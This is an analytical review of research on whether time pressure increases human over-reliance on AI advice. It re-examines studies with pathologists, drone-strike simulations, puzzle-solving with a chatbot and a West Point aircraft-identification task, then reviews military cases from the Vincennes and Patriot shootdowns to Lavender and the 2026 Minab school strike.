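$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{second} - \text{first}|}{|\text{second} - \text{AI}| + |\text{second} - \text{first}|},$$

which is 0 for someone who keeps the first estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the AI's. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

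The measure is flawed because it ignores the direction of a change. If the same pathologist had moved down to 10%, away from the AI, she would still have scored 0.25. A person's two estimates of the same image, made two weeks apart, will also differ somewhat without any advice. If hurried estimates are more erratic, measured reliance could rise even if people don't follow the AI more.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, the team's 2026 paper, analyses the same experiment with a statistical model that deals with the problem of direction. The model treats each second estimate as a weighted average of the first estimate and the AI's prediction. The two had nearly equal weight. The AI's weight was greater under the countdown, but the person's own estimate still counted slightly more. More experienced staff relied on the AI less.

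*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the data to study cases in which the AI agreed with a mistaken first estimate. People relied more on advice that matched their own error, but this link was weaker under time pressure. Time pressure therefore seems to have made them less selective about which advice they used. All three papers describe the same 28 people, so they count as one experiment.

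A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to strike, changes only when an estimate crosses a threshold. The pathologist's answer would change if the estimate moved from 24% to 26%, but not if it moved from 10% to 20%. A deadline can therefore move people's estimates towards a machine's without changing many of their final decisions, unless many cases are close to the threshold.

#### Officers with four seconds

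Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Playing drone operators, they read about the enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure at a target, and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In half of the conditions, an AI made a recommendation after they reviewed the details.

Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The researchers had predicted that time pressure would change decisions by increasing over-reliance on the AI, but they report no effect of time pressure or the AI on how often people attacked. The overall attack rate is a weak test of deference, though, because the effects of wrong advice to attack and wrong advice to hold fire could cancel out. The researchers don't report how often participants followed wrong recommendations.

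Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had an AI (69 compared with 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had only 4 seconds (71 compared with 73). The researchers say the deadline's effect supports the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but people can also feel less responsible for a decision because they had to rush it, whatever the AI advised.

The same paper summarises an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which people chose which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They did miss more of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. This is the most direct evidence here that a deadline makes people worse at catching a machine's mistakes. The task involved comparing the vehicles' suitability, so it resembles planning a strike more than identifying a target.

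### The 30-second experiment

Some writers on military AI cite a much larger effect. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article for Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) reports that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would follow a faulty AI rather than override it. The figure comes from *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania.

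Their participants solved seven written puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly set it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

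The experiment on time pressure had 485 participants, 138 in a laboratory and 347 online. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had no limit. On puzzles without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% with the limit, so the limit did make the task harder. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the limit did not make them more likely to follow it. They did so 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one.

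The tripled odds come from a separate analysis that pooled all of the paper's experiments. It divided people's responses to a wrong chatbot answer into three groups. The shares below use Shaw and Nave's rounded changes to reconstruct the figures without a time limit:

| Response to a wrong answer from the chatbot | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
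| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

Shaw and Nave compared people who followed the wrong answer with those who rejected it and solved the puzzle. The odds of following it rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The estimated increase from their model was 3.19-fold (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88), so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a roughly tenfold increase.

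Almost all of the increase comes from the fall in correct answers, since people followed the chatbot only about 4 percentage points more often. They rejected its wrong answers nearly as often as before, but usually gave a different wrong answer because they didn't have time to work out the right one. "Override" in Gupta's summary must therefore mean "reject the chatbot's answer and give the correct one", which few readers would guess.

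The distinction matters for identifying targets because the largest change in the experiment can occur only when there are more than two possible labels. If the only choices are "enemy" and "civilian", rejecting a wrong label gives the right one. An analyst choosing among many labels might correctly doubt that a vehicle is a rocket launcher but, in her hurry, call it a troop carrier when it is an ambulance.

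The task otherwise has little in common with image identification. The puzzles contained everything people needed to be certain of the answer, whereas a blurred image may never settle what a vehicle is. Participants could also choose whether to consult the chatbot, and did so on only about half of the puzzles, while an analyst often sees the label whether she wants it or not. The comparison is still useful because in both tasks a wrong answer can look obviously right to someone who doesn't check it.

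In another of the paper's experiments, bonuses and feedback together changed people's behaviour far more. Participants who earned a bonus for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while those who received neither rejected 20%. Analysts seldom find out so quickly whether they were right.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from not separating an aid's reliability from how often people accept its errors. When people depend more on a very reliable aid, their total accuracy rises even though they accept more of its rare errors. If an experiment reports only total accuracy, time pressure will therefore look harmless or even helpful. Experiments with very reliable aids also contain few aid errors, so they are unlikely to detect a change in how often people accept them.

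Difficulty also matters. Tunstall and Rice found that hurrying helped less when targets were easy. In an earlier version of Hua and colleagues' experiment, which used a different set of faces, the results were in the same direction but not statistically significant, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues suspect that the faces were too easy to match, so the system could add little.

The order of advice could explain why time pressure harmed assisted screeners in one of Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments but not in the other. It can't be the whole explanation, because a highly reliable aid also protected people from the effects of time pressure in their letter-search study, where reliability and the kind of search may have mattered more.

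The most important difference between experiments is probably whether people have time to check the machine's answer. Suppose an analyst needs 8 seconds to compare a vehicle with its label. Cutting her time from 15 seconds to 4 would force her to guess or defer to the machine. Cutting it from 60 seconds to 15 would still let her check, and cutting it from 6 to 3 would make little difference because she already had too little time. Two experiments that both add time pressure can therefore get different results if only one of them makes checking impossible.

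This would explain several of the findings, though only after the fact. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, so 10 seconds may have been nearly enough, which fits the unchanged rate of automation bias. In the drone-strike study, the information disappeared before the robot spoke, and unlimited time did not restore it. An experimenter could test the idea by measuring how long people need to verify a label, then setting deadlines shorter and longer than that. Without that measurement, finding no difference between two close limits, such as the 7 and 10 seconds in Kahn's aircraft task, is hard to interpret.

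Averages may also hide differences between people. In pilot studies for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs*, many participants said either that they had ignored the AI or that they had relied on it heavily. Similarly, 170 of Shaw and Nave's 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. The time limit cut this group's accuracy on the puzzles from 51.5% to 34%, but over-trust can hardly explain the drop, since they made so little use of the chatbot. An armed force would need to know which of its analysts defer to the AI under a deadline and which ones guess.

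Nearly all of these experiments set a countdown for each item. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real time pressure in pathology comes from the pace needed to get through all the specimens. An analyst with four hundred photographs can similarly give two seconds to one that looks routine and two minutes to one that worries her, as long as she finishes them all. A fixed countdown prevents this, so it may exaggerate the harm from time pressure for analysts who divide their time well. It may also understate the harm for analysts who have learned to accept every plausible label, because they would set aside no extra time for the few that need it.

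## Cadets compared with the public

Most participants in the drone-strike and deadline experiments were students or other civilians, so trained soldiers might do better. Two linked studies gave civilians and military cadets the same aircraft-identification task. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong advice less than half as often as the thousands of civilians tested three years earlier, though the published percentages are easy to misread. The researchers suggest that training made the difference, but that is one of several explanations that fit the results.

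### The aircraft task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed how the two differed in wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape.

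Everyone began with five practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part or all of a feature was hidden. After they answered, a "team member" called the aircraft friendly or enemy. This adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers randomised all of this, including whether the advice was right. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it. In about one in nine rounds, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

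Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds apparently allowed less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the task can't isolate the effect of time.

This study included a human analyst as an adviser, while the drone-strike experiments had no human adviser. People treated the human and AI advisers much alike, deferring somewhat more to the human when both were well tested and somewhat more to the AI when both were still in testing. Participants with perfect practice scores changed about 24% of their answers for a well-tested analyst, 20% for a well-tested AI and 16% for an AI still in testing. The drone-strike participants might therefore have deferred to a confident human partner about as readily as they did to a robot.

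### Experience with AI

Horowitz and Kahn focused on how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. According to their model, people at the bottom of the index changed 20% of their answers after advice from an AI. The share rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

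The fall at the top is less certain than it looks. If $b$ is a person's score on the index, the fitted curve changes the log-odds of switching by

$$1.289\,b - 1.547\,b^2.$$

The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42. Starting from 20%, it falls to 16% only at a score of 1. Nobody scored much above 0.9, where the curve gives about 19%, close to the starting value. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so few contributed to the falling part of the curve.

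Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. A better test is whether people changed the answers they should have changed. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the AI's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This improvement is more useful than changing fewer answers, which a person can do by ignoring the AI.

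### The West Point results

In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect that military personnel who identify aircraft would perform differently from the public. They tested part of that assumption in May 2025 with Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point. Of the 529 cadets in a required international relations course, 236 took part, for a little extra credit. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

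The researchers looked for errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Rates of what the researchers coded as algorithm aversion were almost the same, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the predicted rate of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0 to 21.3%).

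Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the public changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. (These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary tables, which give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public across all advised rounds. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the cadets changed fewer answers on either count.)

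Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had read. But the adviser's description was unrelated to its accuracy in this experiment, so the cadets gained nothing by more often following the adviser described as well tested. Officers who respond to claims about testing are an asset if the claims are true, but if a supplier exaggerates, they could be easier to mislead than people who ignore such claims.

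The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, but among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

### What the percentages count

The paper describes the error analysis as covering trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The number of trials suggests that it covers all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. Each person had five easier rounds, and an AI gave the advice in 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for the public. The expected totals are therefore

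$$236 \times 5 \times 0.44 \approx 519 \quad \text{(cadets)}, \qquad 702 \times 5 \times 0.45 \approx 1{,}580 \quad \text{(public)}.$$

The published totals are 516 and 1,592. The number of disagreement trials should be about half of each total, because advice that is randomly right or wrong contradicts half of all answers, regardless of the person's skill.

The aversion figures support the same conclusion. About 258 of the 516 cadet trials should have had correct advice, and the researchers coded 229 trials as aversion. If the AI had contradicted the cadet in all 229, cadets would have started with the wrong answer on 89% of the trials with correct advice, yet they had been right 77% of the time during practice. In most of the 229, the cadet probably gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and sensibly kept it. This is an inference, because the paper's appendix doesn't give the number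 of trials in which the cadet and the AI disagreed, but the figures are hard to explain otherwise.

If the inference is correct, the aversion rate is a poor measure of aversion. Someone who never changed an answer would score 50% on it, whatever they thought of machines, and both groups changed few answers. That would explain why both scored about 45% and why both seemed far more prone to aversion than to automation bias. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, real rejections of correct advice could account for at most about 12% of the cadets' trials and 24% of the public's. Kahn and colleagues count the equal rates as evidence against their prediction that cadets would be less averse to algorithms, but the prediction could still be right.

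The count of automation bias is sounder, because participants had to change an answer to match wrong advice before the researchers included it. There were 20 such cases among cadets and 143 among the public. How common that makes the error depends on the denominator:

| Share of which trials? | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those in which the advice was wrong (estimated) | 8% | 18% |
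| Those in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer (estimated) | 10% | 35% |

The middle row assumes that half of the advice was wrong. It nearly matches the model's predictions of 8.3% and 18.2%, as expected, because the model used only trials with wrong advice. The adjusted figures are therefore about twice the published percentages mainly because they exclude trials in which the AI was right, and the adjustment itself changed little.

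The bottom row also assumes that practice accuracy carried over, at 77% for cadets and 52% for the public. Cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure and with part of the aircraft hidden. If they were right only 65% of the time, their figure would be 12% rather than 10%. This row comes closest to measuring whether a person catches the machine's error, because people who have already made the same mistake have no right answer to defend. The gap between the groups is wider on this measure than on the published one because the public had fewer right answers to lose.

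### Whether training explains the gap

West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and working with machines. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training made cadets less susceptible to wrong advice, but they acknowledge that their comparison can't prove it. Some of their results count against the idea that knowing about AI was the reason.

Cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index and the public 0.25. In the model of who followed wrong advice, AI background made no detectable difference, but being a cadet cut the odds by about 60%. The curve from the first study doesn't explain the cadets' lower odds either. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are further along it, towards well-calibrated trust, but the fitted curve peaks at almost exactly 0.41, so cadets should have been among the most likely to switch. This comparison is rough because the two studies weighted the index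 differently and the raw averages in the first study peaked at a lower score.

Cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds, the public got 52% right, barely better than chance, even with clear pictures, no time limit and feedback. Cadets got 77% right, so they had much more reason to trust their own answers and would probably have changed fewer of them even if nobody had taught them about AI.

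The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, and skill could affect the result in two opposite ways. Skilled people give more right first answers, so wrong advice contradicts them more often, but they are less likely to change each right answer. If these effects cancel out, practice scores will seem to have no effect in a model that includes every trial with wrong advice. Practice scores did matter in the survey of 9,000, where people with no correct practice answers changed more than 25% of their answers in response to an AI and people with perfect scores changed 18%. Restricting the model to trials where the first answer was right would be a better test.

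It is also unclear why the cadets were so much more skilled. They may have been interested in military aircraft, or may have tried harder than people filling in an online survey. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public sample came from nine countries, and the model didn't adjust for country.

The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the aircraft hadn't changed and the average person's understanding of AI probably hadn't either. But they attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. People who have since seen a chatbot make things up, whether cadets or civilians, might be warier of machine advice.

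Testing civilian students from selective American universities in the same month would remove several of these differences. Randomly assigning cadets to take their AI training before or after the experiment would test the effect of training more directly. If training is responsible, the cadets trained beforehand should catch more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

Even a positive result would leave open how operators would respond. A cadet who has spent twelve minutes with an unfamiliar adviser has had no chance to become complacent, as an analyst might after a year with very reliable software. The analyst also has expertise that the cadet lacks, and experience seemed to help the pathologists in the deadline experiments, where senior staff relied less on the AI. Complacency and expertise work in opposite directions, and the West Point study can't show which has the stronger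 effect.

### Why the rates are lower than in the drone-strike study

Much of the gap between the West Point rates (3.9% and 9.0%) and the drone-strike reversal rates (58% and 67%) comes from what the researchers counted, so the figures are not a direct comparison of how well people resist wrong advice. The drone-strike rates are shares of disagreement trials and include people who abandoned a wrong answer. The West Point rates include only people who abandoned a right answer, apparently as a share of all easier trials with AI advice.

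The overall switching figures allow a fairer comparison. In the survey of 9,000, participants changed 23% of their answers after hearing any advice. About half of that advice contradicted them, so the reversal rate was at most

$$\frac{0.23}{0.5} = 46\%.$$

This figure would be slightly lower if a few people changed answers that the adviser had agreed with. The same calculation, using the rates in the summary tables, gives at most 46% for the young, university-educated public and 28% for cadets. The public's 46% is still below the drone-strike rates, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

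For correct answers alone, the estimates are 10% for cadets and 35% for the public, compared with about 53% in the laboratory drone study. One likely reason for the remaining gap is that participants in the aircraft task could compare the wings and tail with a guide, whereas the drone-strike participants had only their memory. The aircraft participants probably made this comparison before the advice arrived. The example advice screen in the West Point paper's appendix appears to contain only text, so they may have had to rely on memory when deciding whether to keep their answer, but they had at least worked out that answer themselves.

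The harder rounds give some idea of how much this matters, because they hid one feature completely and participants could no longer be sure of the answer. With AI advice, the share of changed answers in the large survey rose by about 3.5 points, which corresponds to about 7 points on the reversal rate. That is a small effect for such a large loss of evidence, but many of these people were close to guessing even with a clear view, so losing a feature may have made little difference. Cadets would be a better test because they could use the guide, but Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their error analysis. Those rounds most resemble the glimpse of a pickup between two walls, where an analyst can't verify the label.

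The drone-strike robot claimed some competence and commented on the participant's answer twice, while the aircraft adviser gave only one line of text, half the time with a warning that it was still being tested. Unlike the drone-strike volunteers, the aircraft participants had also learned from practice rounds how good they were at the task.

### Serving officers and aviators

Most research on serving personnel has not measured whether they catch a wrong label. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from officers like these. Each officer read a series of descriptions of an imaginary AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly combined nine features, such as the system's precision,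 its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. This design, a *conjoint experiment*, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the average rating.

On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and the deadliest systems averaged 0.47. International regulation raised trust, but whether China, Russia or an ally had the same technology did not clearly affect it.

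Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers' stated trust depends on sensible factors. But the officers knew how precise each system was and how many civilians it would kill, information that an analyst looking at a label doesn't have. They also didn't have to identify targets or respond to wrong advice. An officer could rate an imprecise system low and still approve its recommendations under time pressure.

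A US Army experiment found a similar gap between what people say about automation and how they use it. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In a simulator, each aviator handled four jobs at once: monitoring systems, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of these to automation, on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90% in the other two.

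The aviators filled in questionnaires about their trust in automation before the experiment and after each trial. Neither set of answers predicted how much they used the automation. They used the 90% reliable automation no more than the 70% reliable automation, much as Dzindolet's students seemed to give similar weight to aids of very different quality. But with 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the five-minute trials gave the aviators little time to notice the difference in reliability.

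Flight experience didn't predict how well participants performed. Ranes and colleagues conclude that experience alone doesn't shape how aviators use automation, but they report testing flight hours only against task scores, not against automation use.

The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier, rating their workload at about 21 on average when they accepted and 16 when they didn't. This fits the deadline experiments, in which hurried people relied more on an aid, and suggests that professional experience doesn't remove this tendency. However, the aviators who accepted a prompt were handing over a task, not agreeing with a claim about a target. Accepting was often a good decision, since aviators who used the automation more also scored higher.

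## Evidence from military operations

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the machine is wrong and records how each person responds. In a war, investigators have to reconstruct both afterwards, and a strike on the wrong people doesn't by itself show that anyone trusted a machine too much. To count as over-trust under time pressure, a case has to pass four tests:

1. The machine's output was wrong.
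2. The person relied on that output and did not reach the same wrong answer independently.
3. A check was possible, because evidence of the error existed somewhere the person could have looked.
4. Lack of time prevented the check.

The fourth test is the hardest, because it depends on what the person would have done with more time. Few public records can answer that. For the main cases, the evidence supports these verdicts:

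| Case | Machine wrong? | Person relied on it? | Check possible? | Lack of time prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes shoots down an airliner, 1988 | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Patriot battery shoots down a British Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Patriot battery shoots down a US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Israel bombs people listed by Lavender, from 2023 | In some cases | Yes, on officers' accounts | Yes | Disputed |
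| US missiles hit a school in Minab, 2026 | It passed on wrong data | Some staff did, on officials' accounts | Yes | Partly, on officials' accounts |
| US forces nearly board a Chinese ship, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and officials made it | No direct evidence |

The 2019 strike near Barisha fails the first test, since Maven's software was right that there was a vehicle on the road.

### The Vincennes

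On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military jets. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, calculated that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

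The ship's Aegis combat system recorded sensor data, so the inquiry could compare it with the crew's reports. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and that it was descending towards the ship. One operator reported a military code. According to the inquiry, he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield and picked up a different aircraft there.

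Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw. This supports the claim that Aegis supplied correct measurements and people made the identification, which is narrower than Kahn and colleagues' claim that the system had correctly identified a civilian airliner.

The case therefore fails the first two tests. It is also weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the crew never rejected a recommendation that the aircraft was civilian. The captain did rely on a wrong identification, but it came from his own officers. A commander who receives a machine's label through an analyst is in much the same position.

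The operators had time to check whether the aircraft was climbing, because their consoles showed its altitude and two readings a few seconds apart would have been enough. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on what people called out. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate tracking the same aircraft, judged during the same few minutes that it was no threat to his ship. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, so the shortage of time can't account for the whole difference between the two captains' judgments.

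### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

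This is the best documented case that comes close to passing all four tests. The crew acted on a wrong classification. They had tried one check, an electronic request for the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, but got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

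The crew could therefore have checked the identification by waiting, but they believed this was too dangerous. If the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, a minute's delay could have killed them. The board also criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles in general and were not adjusted to the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats and gave them little practice with false alarms.

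It is harder to say whether they trusted the machine more than its accuracy warranted, because that depends on how often such alarms were real. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that every sortie passed a Patriot radar, that the system detected all nine missiles, and that it mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so an alarm would be right only

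$$\frac{9}{9+41} = 18\%$$

of the time. With one mistake in 10,000 sorties, about 69% of alarms would be right. The crews had no such figures, and most sorties would not have crossed any one battery's view. But the example shows how a system can make very few mistakes per aircraft and still be a poor reason to fire. The Defense Science Board reported that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software. It thought that approach suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

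On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a false missile track, possibly caused by interference between several Patriot radars. On his account, the officer in charge responded by ordering the launchers made ready, but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved do not seem to have understood that the order would launch a missile, and once it took effect nobody had time to object. More time to decide would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask which mode the battery was in.

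### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most quoted figure for how long a reviewer spends on a machine-selected target, about 20 seconds, comes from a single article. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to list suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The six intelligence officers he interviewed said that the system had marked up to 37,000 people at one point and that a manual check of several hundred names had found it about 90% accurate. The 20-second figure came from one officer, who said that he handled dozens of targets a day and mainly checked that each was a man.

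The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and stated that analysts must examine each target independently. It did not say how long these examinations took.

The Washington Post's reporting in December 2024 suggests that practice varied. According to the paper, analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a machine's prediction, but only one after the war began. A soldier told the paper that some troops in the Gaza Division had attacked people without any corroboration. If practice did vary, 20 seconds may accurately describe only some officers' work in one phase of the war. Later commentary often leaves out such qualifications. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, repeats +972's report that Israeli personnel often served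 as a "rubber stamp", but doesn't include the military's denial.

If the officers' accounts are accurate, the case meets the first three tests. The list was 90% accurate, so it contained errors, the officers acted on it, and they could have examined the underlying intelligence. But checking whether a target is male can catch only the errors that put a woman on the list. A male civil servant or a male relative with a similar name would pass the check no matter how long the officer spent on it.

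The fourth test is in doubt because the check may have been brief for reasons other than lack of time. According to Abraham, the army approved the use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after the sample had shown 90% accuracy, and officers then had no duty to examine the raw intelligence. This decision about acceptable error would have allowed quick approvals even when officers had time for a longer check.

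Knowing the system's accuracy is also not enough to determine whether the officers over-trusted it. If each name has a 90% chance of being right, striking without further checks makes sense only to someone who considers killing a wrongly listed person less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. This comparison leaves out the families and neighbours who died in the same strikes. Someone who gives those deaths much weight should have demanded more evidence, even if they fully understood how accurate the software was.

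### Maven's speed and accuracy in the war with Iran

The United States' war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials credited the Maven Smart System with identifying the top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons.

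An opinion article in War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the average time between strikes, and planners had prepared many of the targets before the strikes began. It would be the same whether a planner had spent three minutes or three hours on a target.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives a better indication. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry told its reporters that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. But this figure covers only the preparation of lists, not how long anyone then spent reviewing a single entry.

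Published figures for Maven's accuracy are older. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in early 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. If those rates also held for objects that were not tanks, and the errors were independent, Maven would be right in only

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.16}{0.60 \times 0.16 + 0.84 \times 0.40} \approx 22\%$$

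of its disagreements with a soldier over whether something was a tank. A soldier who usually gave way would be over-trusting it badly.

Those figures don't show that anyone did so in 2026. They cover one kind of vehicle and exclude false alarms. The software has also changed since then, and no comparable test of the version used against Iran is public. The figures also don't help explain the war's most notorious error, which did not begin with software misreading a picture.

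### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children, while Klare puts the toll at over 170. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as a military site.

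#### An old record and a missing warning

The mistake began years before Maven proposed the target. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes to the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's headline refers to a note "saying one was a school", but the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications. Military Times reports that sources briefed on early findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

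The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the walls and playground were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it did show the school and nobody recognised it. More time would have helped only if the school was visible in the imagery, or if staff had used the time to find a newer picture.

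Maven received the old classification along with those of other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended strike targets for the first day. On the public evidence, this was a data error, because the software correctly processed a false record. Nobody has reported that Maven misclassified the building from a picture or invented a military use for it, which would be AI errors.

The officials nonetheless said that some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained where that expectation came from. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but added that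 users' ideas about such tools often differ from the contract.

If the officials are right, this mistake resembles an error of omission, and also that of the gunner who takes a missing "friend" signal to mean "enemy". When software doesn't check the age of its data, the absence of a warning is no evidence that a target is up to date. Giving the staff an accuracy figure for Maven's recognition of tanks would not have corrected the mistake, because they were wrong about what the system did.

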